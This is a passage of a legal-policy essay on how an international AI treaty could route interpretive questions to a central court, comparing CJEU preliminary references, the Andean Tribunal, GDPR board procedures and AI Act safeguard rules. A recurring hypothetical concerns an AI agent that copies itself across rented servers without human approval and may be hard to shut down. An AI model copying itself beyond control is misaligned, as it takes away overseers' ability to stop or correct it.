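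*Derecho administrativo en el marco de la comunidad andina* (Diez Canseco Núñez and Sasaki Otani, 2021) sets out the Tribunal's reasoning. The Tribunal defined "national judge" by the purpose of the procedure, which is to have the same rule applied in the same way in all four countries. An answer at the agency stage makes application uniform from the first time someone invokes the rule, and it also limits officials' discretion. The Tribunal's best argument was that many administrative decisions are never appealed, so conflicting interpretations could become established without a court ever seeing them. A state is also responsible under Andean law for what its agencies do, so a trade mark office that misread the rule could put the country in breach.

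An agency referring a question for the first time must show that it meets six conditions. It must be a permanent body created by law, with compulsory powers and a duty to apply Andean law. Its procedure must give both sides a hearing and respect due process, and its decisions must be impartial. These conditions are nearly the same as the CJEU's, but the Andean Tribunal left out the strict separation between judicial and administrative functions, a test the Czech railway regulator later failed. By 2018 the Tribunal had accepted questions from the intellectual property offices of all four countries.

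Requests to the Tribunal rose from an average of 172 a year between 2008 and 2013 to 325 in 2014 and 691 in 2015. Colombia sent 397 of the 2015 requests, Peru 218, Ecuador 42 and Bolivia 34. The Tribunal resolved 734 cases in 2019, its highest total, and 439 in 2020, during the pandemic. It received 6,441 cases between 1984 and February 2021, 4,324 of them since 2013. Intellectual property accounted for almost 90% of its work.

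The figures do not separate agencies' requests from those of courts and arbitrators, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agencies. Diez Canseco Núñez and Sasaki Otani attribute it largely to agency access, but they also credit a new specialist court chamber in Lima and the Tribunal's campaign to publicise Andean law. Diez Canseco is a former president of the Tribunal and so not a neutral witness to its success. The rules also inflated the numbers, because courts of last instance had to refer even questions that the Tribunal had already answered. Since March 2023, judges have been able to rely on an earlier published answer, according to *Acto Aclarado* (García Rodríguez and Santos Pérez, 2024), a guide published by the Tribunal.

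Rejanovinschi Talledo, in *El «juez andino» en temas de propiedad intelectual*, objects to the Tribunal's criteria for recognising agencies because, in Peru, various bodies that decide intellectual property disputes would consider themselves excused from cooperating with the Tribunal. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by listing the eligible regulators in an annex, leaving no doubt about which bodies qualify.

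A regulator that enforces an AI prohibition, however, acts against a company on the public's behalf, which makes it more like the Greek competition authority than the Peruvian trade mark office. In a contested trade mark case, an office often decides between two private parties, an applicant and a business that opposes the application.

### How EU regulators settle disputes without a reference

EU regulators have ways to obtain a common answer, but none starts in a court. For AI, the main one is the safeguard procedure in Article 81 of the AI Act, adapted from older EU product safety laws. It builds on Article 79, and for a suspected prohibited practice the two articles work as follows.

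1. **Order.** A national authority finds a breach and orders the company to correct it, withdraw the system or recall it. The authority sets the time limit, which cannot exceed 15 working days.
2. **National measure.** If the company does not comply, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country. It notifies the European Commission and the other member states without undue delay.
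3. **Objections.** The other authorities and the Commission have 30 days from receiving the notification to object. For other breaches they have three months. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.
4. **Evaluation.** If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the national authority and the company and evaluates the measure.
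5. **Decision.** The Commission decides whether the measure is justified within 60 days of the original notification. For other breaches it has six months.
6. **Effect.** If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system. If it rejects the measure, the first state must withdraw it.

In the case of the self-copying agent, State A's regulator would ban the agent and State B's would object. Both countries would get the same answer about two months after the notification, whereas an average preliminary ruling took 16.9 months in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026). The procedure has applied only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether the Commission can meet its deadlines.

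It also has a large gap, because other authorities can object only to a measure, and a regulator that examines a system and clears it has not taken one. If State B had been the only country to look at the agent, no other authority could have objected to its lenient reading. A measure can also become common policy by default if no authority spots the problem within 30 days. The Commission decides only whether one measure against one system was justified. Its reasons will show how it reads the prohibition, but a later dispute about a different system may require another decision.

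Data protection regulators have a slower procedure that focuses more on the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads any cross-border case. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority rejects the objection, it must send the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities.

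Article 65 gives the board one month to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, and a second month if the subject is complex. If it cannot reach that majority in time, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, with the chair's vote breaking a tie. The national authorities may not decide the matter themselves in the meantime. The lead authority has one month from the board's notification to issue a final decision that follows the board's.

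A data protection regulator can also consult the European Data Protection Board before any dispute arises. This procedure, under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, is the closest EU law comes to a preliminary reference by a regulator. The regulator can request an opinion on any matter of general application, and the board has eight weeks to reply, with a possible extension of six. Ireland's authority used the procedure in September 2024 to ask, among other things, when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and the board answered in December. If an authority does not follow such an opinion, any other authority concerned or the Commission can bring the matter back to the board for a binding decision.

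A company that loses before the board will want a court to review the decision. WhatsApp sought such a review after an Irish investigation into whether it had told people clearly enough how it used their data. In July 2021 the board required the Irish authority to find additional infringements, treat a scrambled form of non-users' phone numbers as personal data, and increase the fine. The Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million the following month. WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in an Irish court and the board's decision in the EU's General Court. The General Court dismissed the case without examining the merits because it considered that only the Irish decision directly affected the company.

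On 10 February 2026 the CJEU reversed that ruling in WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board (C-97/23 P). According to the court's digest for that month, the board's decision was open to challenge because it was the board's final position and bound the national authorities. It concerned WhatsApp directly because the Irish authority could not depart from it on the points the board had decided. The judges sent the case back to the General Court to consider whether the board had been right.

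Under the ruling, a national court can hear a challenge to the final decision while the EU courts in Luxembourg hear one to the board's decision. A national judge whose case depends on the board's decision should normally wait for the EU courts to rule, or else refer a question about that decision's validity. The company has two months to bring its EU case, and the period can start when the board publishes the decision on its website. According to recital 143 of the GDPR, a company that could have challenged the board's decision but missed the deadline cannot later have a national court refer a question about its validity.

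The board settled the regulators' disagreement in about two months. Four and a half years later, the EU courts had decided only that WhatsApp was entitled to challenge the board's decision. An AI treaty with a central regulator should therefore specify who may challenge the regulator's decisions, in which court and by when, so that companies and judges do not spend years arguing over whether a challenge is allowed.

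### Bodies outside the system

Some of the bodies that apply a shared rule will belong to no participating state. The European Patent Office in Munich, for example, is not an EU institution, and its member countries include Switzerland and Turkey. In 1999 it copied into its own rules an EU provision that bars patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos. When the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation applied for a patent on embryonic stem cells, it asked the office's highest judicial body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, to refer the question of what that bar meant to the CJEU.

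The Enlarged Board refused in November 2008, in decision G 2/06. It accepted that the office's boards of appeal act as courts, but they belong to an international organisation rather than an EU member state, and the organisation's treaty gives them no power to refer. The Enlarged Board then interpreted the provision itself, three years before the CJEU did so in the first of its stem cell rulings. The two bodies had the final word on nearly identical text but could not consult each other.

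A court shared by several countries can refer if all of them belong to the system. In 1997 the CJEU accepted that the Benelux Court, which serves Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, could do so. In 2011 it refused to accept references from the complaints board of the European Schools because the board belonged to a separate international organisation, even though the EU and its member states had set up the schools by treaty. If the parties to an AI treaty expect a regional court or another treaty's tribunal to apply the red lines, they should name it in the text.

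Courts in a non-member country can take part on the same basis. UK courts kept the right to refer questions in a few fields after the United Kingdom left the EU. They may refer questions about the residence and related rights of people who moved between the UK and the EU before the end of 2020, if the case begins within a set period, generally eight years. Under a separate arrangement, they may also refer questions about the EU rules on trade, VAT and state aid that still apply in respect of Northern Ireland. The first UK reference since Brexit took full effect, Crossryn (C-682/25), reached the CJEU in 2025. The five-year gap suggests that a right to refer may go unused for a long time when it covers only narrow fields. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have been able to authorise their courts to refer questions to the CJEU since 1994, under their agreement with the EU, but none has done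 so.

Private arbitrators may also have to interpret an AI prohibition, for example if a customer refuses to pay the company in the hypothetical on the ground that its agent is illegal, and their contract sends the dispute to arbitration. Since 1982, the CJEU has refused questions from arbitrators whom the parties appoint. The Andean Tribunal requires arbitrators to refer when their award is not open to ordinary appeal, although in 2021 it limited this duty to cases they cannot decide without interpreting Andean law. The Andean rule suits AI prohibitions better, because arbitration is usually confidential and an arbitrator's divergent reading of a prohibition could stay hidden for years.

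### Three designs for AI

Questions would reach the central interpreter soonest if regulators could refer them directly. This would have spared the Greek wholesalers most of their wait, and it would cover decisions that no one appeals. The regulator would still have to pause its case while it waited for an answer. Regulators would probably also ask more often than courts do, which the Andean figures suggest but do not prove. The CJEU would struggle to handle many more questions, since it received 954 cases of all kinds in 2025 and completed 774. References would be less independent unless the treaty separated the officials who write the question from those who investigate, and gave the company a chance to comment on the draft.

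If regulators had to go through a national court, a judge would filter out weak questions and write the rest. Few questions would reach the international court, and the company would face an independent court from the start, but the process would be slower. Ireland's data protection authority took this route in 2016, when it doubted the validity of a Commission decision on transfers of personal data to the United States. It sued Facebook's Irish subsidiary and the privacy campaigner Max Schrems so that the Irish High Court could refer the issue. The High Court took nearly two years to do so, referring the question in May 2018, and the CJEU ruled in July 2020.

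A central regulator that decides first, subject to court review, can settle a dispute within about two months, as the AI Act requires for prohibited practices. The court hears only contested decisions, so its workload stays manageable. But an executive body makes the first decision, which takes effect in every country before any judge has considered it. Inside the EU, governments accept this from the Commission partly because the CJEU can annul its decisions. A global treaty would have to create both the regulator and the court. States that distrust each other would also fight over who ran the regulator, as the veto in the draft superintelligence agreement suggests.

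For a global treaty, the route through a national court seems the best starting point, provided it does not take two years. Each state could designate one court to receive applications from its AI regulator, and that court would have 30 days to refer the question or explain a refusal. State A's regulator could apply before reaching a decision, and also when State B's regulator had cleared a system that operated in State A. That would close the gap in Article 81, because State A's regulator would no longer need State B to take a measure first. States with a regional regulator, such as the EU's members, could keep their faster procedure for disputes among themselves and send any contested readings that arise in it to the treaty's interpreter.

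Direct references by regulators would remain useful where a state has no court that can act within 30 days. The treaty could let agencies make them if they meet the six Andean conditions and separate investigation from decision-making, as Spain did before the merger. None of these routes would help when a regulator is sure of its own reading, because it would have no reason to seek a reference.

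## Deciding when a reference is compulsory

A court that is confident of its own reading, like a confident regulator, has little reason to refer a question, so some conflicting readings will never reach the international court if a treaty leaves the choice entirely to judges. But if the treaty makes every reference compulsory, easy questions will crowd out the hard ones, as they did at the Andean Tribunal until 2023.

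Article 267 lets lower courts choose whether to refer and obliges only courts of last instance to do so. The duty falls on these courts because no higher national court can correct their misreadings, which become the law of the whole country. If a party can ask the supreme court for leave to appeal, that counts as a remedy, so the duty falls on the supreme court and the court below keeps its discretion.

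### The CILFIT exceptions

In 1974 a group of textile firms sued Italy's health ministry over an inspection levy on imported wool. When the case reached the Court of Cassation, the ministry argued that the meaning of the European rules was too obvious to need a reference. The Italian judges asked the CJEU whether the duty to refer depended on real doubt. In *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), the CJEU replied that a party cannot force a reference merely by claiming that a question exists, and that a court of last instance may decide the point itself in three situations:

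- the answer could not affect the outcome of the case
- the CJEU has already settled the point, even in a different type of case
- the correct answer is "so obvious as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt"

Lawyers call the last exception acte clair. The European Commission had earlier suggested that judges could skip the reference if the answer would be obvious to "any lawyer with a modicum of experience". The CJEU chose a much harder test, under which national judges must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of the other member states and to the CJEU. They must also compare the different language versions, allow for the special vocabulary of European law, and read the provision in the light of its purpose. The Community had seven official languages at the time and the EU now has 24, so hardly any court can make the full comparison. An AI treaty in the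 UN's six languages would be easier to compare, but State B's supreme court would still have to check whether the Arabic and Chinese words for "autonomously" are equally open to dispute.

Michal Bobek, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice of the European Union, wrote in 2021 that law students had always liked CILFIT more than courts of last instance did. He proposed that courts no longer ask what a judge believes other judges would think. Under his proposal, a court of last instance would have to refer a general question of interpretation if the question had more than one reasonably possible answer and existing case law did not answer it.

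The judges kept the CILFIT test but refined it in Consorzio Italian Management, a dispute over a contract to clean Italian railway stations. According to *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), they held that a provision can have several possible readings and still leave no reasonable doubt about its meaning. However, a court that learns of conflicting decisions, in its own or another member state, must be "particularly vigilant" before it treats the answer as obvious. If it decides not to refer, its judgment must show which exception applies.

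If a court in State A upheld the regulator's finding against the self-copying agent, this rule would require State B's supreme court to consider more carefully whether the meaning was obvious, but not to make a reference. The supreme court could acknowledge the foreign judgment, call it plainly wrong and decide the case itself.

### Courts that filter appeals or give short reasons

Many supreme courts choose which appeals to hear. If such a court rejects an appeal without giving reasons, it can avoid the duty to refer, and no one will know whether it considered the question.

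The Slovenian company Kubera imported 87,600 cans of Red Bull from Turkey, and customs officers detained them while the drink's manufacturer pursued an intellectual property claim. Kubera argued that the EU customs regulation did not cover cans that the manufacturer had produced itself, and asked the Slovenian Supreme Court either to accept that reading or to refer the question. Slovenian law allowed the court to refuse leave to appeal by stating in general terms that the legal conditions were not met. In *KUBERA, trgovanje s hrano in pijačo, d.o.o. v Republika Slovenija* (2024), the CJEU held that a supreme court must first check whether it has a duty to refer and, if it does not refer the question, must explain which CILFIT exception applies. It may still reject an appeal on a purely procedural ground, for instance because a new argument would change the subject of the dispute.

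The Dutch Council of State instead hears every immigration appeal, but to save time it may dismiss one in a couple of standard sentences. Between 2020 and 2023 it gave 11,047 immigration judgments on the merits, about 9,400 of them with summary reasons. It told the CJEU that explaining every refusal to refer would take too long, particularly because some requests for a reference came with no argument.

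In *Remling* (2026), the CJEU held that a court of last instance must give "specific and concrete" reasons, not standard wording, for relying on an exception to the duty to refer. This applies even if nobody requested a reference, provided that a party relied on EU law. A brief explanation will usually do if the question is irrelevant, and a citation can be enough if the CJEU has already answered an identical question. A court that calls the answer obvious must say why it thinks other supreme courts would agree, though it need not prove this in detail. It can also adopt any explanation the lower court gave.

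Both national courts have since changed their practice, according to the Judicial Network of the European Union's *News@JNEU* (2026). The Slovenian Supreme Court refused Kubera leave to appeal and explained that the law's meaning was obvious. In later cases it has required applicants to show that a reasonably informed court could read the EU rule in several ways and that the answer could change the result. It also held that it only has to consider a reference when a party proposes one, which is hard to reconcile with Remling. The Dutch Council of State announced on 2 April 2026, nine days after the judgment, that it would state explicitly why it was not referring, although its reasons would still be brief in some cases.

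*Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral*, a commentary on Kubera, warns that applying the duty rigorously could make supreme courts' work harder. Nilsson, a doctoral researcher at Umeå University, expects the duty to give reasons to strengthen the parties' position in a procedure that the CJEU has traditionally treated as a dialogue between courts. Hilpold (2026) is more cautious in *Per Aspera ad Astra*, arguing that Remling will make refusals somewhat harder but that parties still have no right to a reference and the CILFIT exceptions have not changed.

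An AI treaty should copy the duty to give reasons when a court declines to refer a question. A red line is likely to produce few cases, so the duty would add little work, and it would let other governments see when courts do this. A court could still misread the treaty and explain carefully why its reading is obviously right.

### Sanctions for failing to refer

A litigant who suspects an unlawful refusal can sue the state for damages. The CJEU established this in 2003 in *Köbler*, an Austrian professor's claim over a decision of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court. Köbler received nothing because the CJEU did not consider the Austrian court's error serious enough.

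Two judgments of 8 September 2026, which the CJEU summarised in *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026), show how difficult such claims remain. In the Romanian case, a farmer had lost a dispute over how much land qualified for agricultural aid, and the Bucharest Court of Appeal had refused in 2012 to refer the issue. The CJEU held that a failure to refer is never enough by itself to establish liability. The national court must also have breached a rule that gives rights to individuals, but the rule on identifying farmland existed only to protect the EU's budget.

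The Portuguese claim came from former employees of the airline Air Atlantis, who lost their jobs in 1993. Portugal's Supreme Court rejected their case in 2009 without making a reference to the CJEU. In 2015 the CJEU ruled that the Supreme Court should have made one, and that the employees' reading of the law had been correct. The lower Portuguese courts still refused compensation. The CJEU has now listed several factors that point to a serious breach, but the Supreme Court must make the final assessment of its own 2009 decision, and the employees were still waiting 33 years after their dismissal.

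The requirement of individual rights would leave a large gap in the enforcement of AI red lines. A ban on generating intimate images of people without their consent clearly protects the people in the images, so a victim might be able to claim damages. But a ban on self-copying software protects the public as a whole, and if State B's supreme court wrongly refused to refer a question about that second ban, perhaps nobody could claim damages.

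The European Commission can also bring infringement proceedings against the state. It won such a case in *Commission v France* on 4 October 2018. France's Council of State had to decide a dispute about taxing dividends from foreign subsidiaries. It departed from a CJEU judgment on a British tax without asking the CJEU whether that judgment also applied to the French system. The CJEU held that the answer had not been obvious. Sixty years after the founding treaty took effect, this was the CJEU's first finding that a state had broken EU law because its supreme court had failed to refer. An AI treaty would lack even this occasional sanction unless it created a body with the power to sue states.

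The European Court of Human Rights treats an unexplained refusal to refer as a possible breach of the right to a fair hearing. It first found a violation on this ground in 2014, against Italy, and in December 2025 it ruled against Germany in *Gondert v. Germany*. Germany's Federal Court had refused leave to appeal with little more than a statement that it had considered the duty to refer, according to Sud.ua's *If a national court refuses to refer to the EU Court*. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in Remling that the litigant must have asked for a reference and argued for it, and that human rights law guarantees an explanation, not the reference itself. In State B, the company would have won its case, so it would have nothing to complain about.

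The threat of personal penalties can lead judges to refer too many questions. In Centro Petroli Roma, Italy's Council of State thought the national rules on fuel warehouses were compatible with EU law. It referred the question anyway, for the second time in the same case, because Italian law could make its judges personally liable if they refused. On 11 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that judges who explain a refusal cannot be liable merely for refusing. It reserved personal liability for exceptional cases, such as a serious violation of the law or arbitrary conduct. A treaty on AI should follow that ruling, to keep judges from referring questions only to protect themselves and to deny governments a means of intimidating them.

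### Which courts refer, and why

The CJEU's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) records 580 references to the Court of Justice, including one from the United Kingdom. The EU's General Court received another 65, on subjects such as VAT and air passengers' rights. The table compares some national totals with Eurostat's population figures for January 2025.

| Country | Population (millions) | References to Court of Justice | References to General Court | Total per million inhabitants |
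|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 6.4 | 42 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Austria | 9.2 | 47 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Poland | 36.5 | 63 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Italy | 58.9 | 110 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 83.6 | 61 | 21 | 1.0 |
| France | 68.6 | 17 | 0 | 0.2 |

Austrian courts referred more than 20 times as many questions per person as French courts. Croatia, Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta sent one each, and Cyprus sent none. A single controversy can dominate a country's total in a given year. Many of the Italian references concerned which countries are safe to return asylum seekers to, while the Polish ones were mainly about consumer credit and unfair terms in consumer contracts.

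Over the longer term, Germany has sent by far the most references, and countries that joined earlier have generally sent more, according to Ovádek's *Judicial Proceedings in the European Union* (2026). But length of membership cannot explain the 2025 rates, since France was a founding member and Bulgaria joined only in 2007. The political scientists Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell found in 1998 that references rose with trade between member states, because trade creates disputes about European rules. In 2009 Marlene Wind, Dorte Sindbjerg Martinsen and Gabriel Pons Rotger linked low rates to political traditions in which parliament has the last word and judges seldom overrule it, as in Denmark.

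Other explanations focus on the people involved. Karen Alter argued that lower courts used references to get around the superior courts in their own countries. In *The Ghostwriters* (2022), Tommaso Pavone showed that many judges were reluctant to use the procedure, and that a small group of lawyers found suitable cases and sometimes drafted the references themselves. Drawing on Pavone's work, Bobić (2025) notes in *The Court of Justice and the Governor's Dilemma* that the highest courts refer more questions per court than the far more numerous lower courts. Bobić fears that too much control from the Court of Justice could make the highest courts less willing to cooperate, and would accept that some cases involving EU law go unreferred. That is reasonable when thousands of cases raise similar issues, but harder to accept for a red line that may reach a supreme court once in a decade.

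References can be rare where litigation is scarce, as regional courts outside Europe show. The East African Court of Justice opened in 2001 but received its first reference, from Uganda's High Court, only in 2014. The Caribbean Community's treaty has a stricter rule than the EU, because it obliges every national court to refer a question to the Caribbean Court of Justice if it needs the answer to decide the case. The Caribbean court nevertheless appears to have received no references in its first 15 years. The Andean Tribunal is busy mainly because companies constantly dispute trade marks and patents. AI red lines are likely to produce few cases, so a compulsory procedure in an AI treaty could easily go unused.

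### When the developer's home state never asks

If the company that runs the self-copying agent is based in State B, the government there may be content with the lenient reading. The company has won, so it will not appeal. If State B's authorities do not appeal either, the case ends in a lower court that had no duty to refer it. Other developers then have a reason to move to State B.

State B cannot always keep its reading this way. The company also serves customers in State A, whose courts could refer the same question, and a ruling that bound every party to the treaty would bind State B too. But if a developer runs an agent only inside its own data centres in State B, no foreign court is likely to have a case about it. Some of the most dangerous behaviour that red lines would forbid, including uncontrolled self-copying, could occur there before the developer released anything.

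One remedy is to make a reference compulsory once authorities in two states have interpreted the same term differently. The acte clair exception would then be unavailable, so the duty to refer would not depend on how certain the judge felt. This goes further than the vigilance that Consorzio requires, and it should apply to any court with a pending case, because a dispute about AI may never reach the highest court. Judges would need a public register of decisions to know that a conflict existed. A court could still avoid the duty by saying that the foreign case involved different facts. And if only State B's courts had considered the term, there would be no conflict to trigger the duty.

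Another state could fill that gap if the treaty let it refer the question directly. European law has two precedents. A 1971 protocol to the Brussels Convention, which governed jurisdiction and the enforcement of civil judgments, let a designated national authority ask the CJEU for a ruling when a final judgment from its own country conflicted with a judgment from another country. That would not help State A, because only State B's authority could ask about State B's judgment. Article 68(3) of the European Community Treaty, in force from 1999 to 2009, was broader. It let any participating member state, the Council or the Commission ask what the Community's rules on asylum, immigration and civil justice meant. Rulings under either provision did not change final judgments. Neither provision seems to have been used, perhaps because governments saw little benefit in using up political goodwill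 on an abstract point of law.

A government might be more willing to use such a power when a dangerous AI system is involved, but rival states could misuse it to harass each other's developers. The treaty should therefore require the requesting state to identify a published decision and explain which term it thinks the foreign authority misread.

A treaty secretariat could refer questions without starting a dispute between two governments. It would also be well placed to maintain the register and spot conflicts. But its budget and senior appointments would depend on the member states, so it might hesitate to question a decision that favoured one of the most powerful. Even the Commission, which is far more independent, took decades to win a case over a failure to refer. The secretariat should therefore be required to refer a question if the register shows two conflicting readings and no court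 has referred it within 60 days.

The best combination is a duty to refer for courts with a pending case, the secretariat as a backstop, and a right for other states to challenge an interpretation that only one authority has considered. As under the European precedents, the company would keep the benefit of its final judgment but would have to follow the central interpreter's ruling from then on. This depends on other countries learning what State B has decided, so each state should have to register, within 30 days, every decision that interprets a red line, including a regulator's decision to close an investigation without action.

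## Framing the question and separating law from fact

A court that refers the wrong question may get no useful answer. Copying the EU's division between interpreting the rule and finding the facts would probably cause problems in an AI treaty, because lawyers often cannot settle what a technical prohibition means until they know how the technology works.

### Who decides what

Under Article 94 of the CJEU's Rules of Procedure, an order for reference must explain why the national court needs an answer. It must also set out the facts on which the questions rest, though this account can be provisional. The CJEU takes those facts as given. It does not check whether the national judge was right to believe one expert over another, but it can ask the judge to clarify the order.

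This suits both courts, because the national judge has seen the evidence and the CJEU gives an answer that courts in other member states can use.

The legal scholar Takis Tridimas observed in 2011 that some of the CJEU's answers are so specific that only one outcome is possible, while others offer guidance or leave the matter almost entirely to the national court. A specific answer makes the law more uniform, but it brings the CJEU close to deciding a case on evidence it has not heard.

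Technical prohibitions raise a further difficulty because their meaning can depend on facts about the technology. In 1942 the American law professor Kenneth Culp Davis distinguished facts about the parties to a case from facts about the world that a decision-maker uses to settle a point of law or policy. In the case of the self-copying agent, whether the engineers approved a copy is a fact about the parties. Whether people can reliably shut down such software once it has spread across rented servers is a fact about the world. If people cannot, the regulator has a much stronger argument that the treaty's ban requires human approval of each copy.

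A finding by State B's court on that point would shape the law in countries whose courts never saw the evidence behind it. The central interpreter is not obviously better placed to decide it, because it would learn about the technology mainly from the order and from written observations that governments and companies submit without cross-examination.

### How questions fail

The CJEU presumes that a national court's questions are relevant, but it refuses to answer if they are plainly unrelated to the dispute, if the problem is hypothetical, or if the order for reference omits facts or law that the judges need. The first references on AI show how easily a national court can run into these limits.

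The earliest reference came from the Sofia District Court on 25 November 2024. The mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria had sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the customer argued that the operator's automatic invoicing fell under Article 86(1) of the AI Act. That provision gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them.

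The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions. One is whether the judge can demand the operator's source code. Another is whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a company uses an automated system. Seven concern how the operator calculated its charges and do not mention automation.

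Article 86 did not yet apply when the court asked about it. Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 with certain exceptions, and Article 86 is not among them. However, *Article 113*, another reproduction of the amended text, shows that the rules classifying Annex III uses as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it may have little practical effect before then.

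Even perfect timing would probably not have helped the Bulgarian customer, because Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, but not phone bills. The questions about charges have a better chance, because the consumer directives behind them have applied for years.

The same court made a second reference, C-245/25, in a dispute between two insurers. An expert had used software to help prepare a report the judge intended to rely on. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (January 2026) described a reference about software that simulates road accidents. This is almost certainly C-245/25, since the two questions MLex summarised match the first two of the ten in that case.

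The second question is whether Article 101 of the EU treaty allows a judge to use a report produced with software designed for a market outside the EU. Article 101 bans cartels and has no obvious connection to the evidence in an insurance claim. The ninth question is whether a court may refer questions about rules that do not yet apply.

EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reduces the ten questions to three. One of them, whether Annex III covers software used by an expert, deserves an answer. The annex covers systems intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf", which on a literal reading leaves out such software. EU Law Radar doubts that the risk of bias or error depends on who runs the program, since the result ends up in the same judgment. The referring court could have put this question to the CJEU directly in a shorter order.

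Both cases were still pending in May 2026, when Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, concluded that neither could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. Smith knew of no other cases before the EU courts that invoked the Act's substantive provisions. If that is right, no national court had yet referred a question about the prohibitions in Article 5, although most of those prohibitions had applied for more than a year.

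The difficulty in Like Company v Google (C-250/25) is evidence. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, claims that Google used its articles to train the language models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Budapest court referred the case on 3 April 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case against Google*. It asked four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

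The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the reference "factually murky" because it confuses the chatbot with the language model and with a search engine. The distinction matters because developers train a model on text in advance, whereas a chatbot like Gemini can also fetch news articles from the web when a user asks a question. The European Commission considered only a small part of the reference admissible, according to the blog post *First AI case on copyright but authors* (2026).

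Advocate General Maciej Szpunar was more generous on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the request as admissible overall but advises the judges to reject the two training questions as hypothetical. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right in dispute covers only "online use", which does not include training. Szpunar still took the provisional view that EU law generally permits training on copyright works, under an exception for text and data mining.

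The judges have not yet ruled. If they follow this advice, they will leave the training questions open, even though the answers matter to many other publishers and developers. Similarly, if a regulator enforcing a red line suspects that a model can copy itself but can prove only that the model rented servers, a question about self-copying would be hypothetical and could go unanswered.

To assess the chatbot's answers, Szpunar proposes that the Hungarian court ask whether the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier to reach an article, and whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. This test has roughly the right level of detail for a preliminary ruling, because it identifies which facts the national court should look for but leaves that court to decide them.

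Other parts of the opinion depend on facts that nobody has proved. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) found that 34 of the opinion's 239 points assert something about the market, 18 of them without a source. For example, Szpunar argues that publishers who can block chatbots are in a strong bargaining position. Schrepel objects that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, as the opinion acknowledges, so a publisher that blocks them risks disappearing from search results. Szpunar also says that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place, but that is for the Hungarian court to decide.

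A question can also fail because the case does not depend on the answer. In Spielerschutz Sigma (C-683/24), an Austrian company that funds gamblers' lawsuits paid a lawyer for advice on a new Maltese gambling law. The lawyer advised that the law clearly breached EU law and that Maltese courts would not apply it. When a Maltese court applied it anyway, the company sued the lawyer for the fee and its losses, and the Vienna Commercial Court asked the CJEU whether the Maltese law was compatible with EU law.

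The link between a dispute and the rule in question must be real and concrete. On 19 November 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to answer an Austrian court's question because that link was missing. The Court's *Das Vorabentscheidungsersuchen eines österreichischen Gerichts* (2026) explains that under Austrian law the liability of the lawyer being sued depended on whether the advice was reasonably defensible when given, not on whether it was correct. A lawsuit against the lawyer who told the company that its self-copying agent was legal would fail the test for the same reason.

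The CJEU is right to refuse questions like the one from Vienna, since answering them would let parties obtain legal opinions through artificial or irrelevant disputes. Other defects are easier to repair, and the CJEU often rewords a badly worded question itself. An AI treaty should go further, because a rejected question about a red line may not come up again for years. The interpreter's registry could check each order within two weeks and return a defective one with a list of what is missing. Publishing a model order would also help.

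### Four references on contested technology

The CJEU has decided references on human embryos, gene editing, passenger screening and credit scoring. In each, the judges had to apply legal wording to a technology that was changing or that few lawyers understood. Two of the disputes needed a second reference.

| Case | Referring court | Referred | Decided | Disputed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brüstle (C-34/10) | German Federal Court of Justice | December 2009 | 18 October 2011 | "human embryos" |
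| International Stem Cell (C-364/13) | High Court, London | April 2013 | 18 December 2014 | "human embryos" |
| Confédération paysanne (C-528/16) | French Council of State | October 2016 | 25 July 2018 | exemption for "mutagenesis" |
| Confédération paysanne II (C-688/21) | French Council of State | November 2021 | 7 February 2023 | exemption for "mutagenesis" |
| Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19) | Belgian Constitutional Court | October 2019 | 21 June 2022 | "pre-determined criteria" |
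| SCHUFA (C-634/21) | Wiesbaden Administrative Court | October 2021 | 7 December 2023 | automated "decision" |

**Human embryos.** The EU's 1998 directive on biotechnology patents bars patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos but does not define an embryo. Oliver Brüstle, a German neurobiologist, held a patent on precursors of nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells, which researchers hoped to use against diseases such as Parkinson's. Greenpeace asked the German courts to annul the patent. The Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU what counted as an embryo, whether the bar extended to scientific research, and whether it applied when the patent did not claim any use of embryos but obtaining the cells required destroying embryos.

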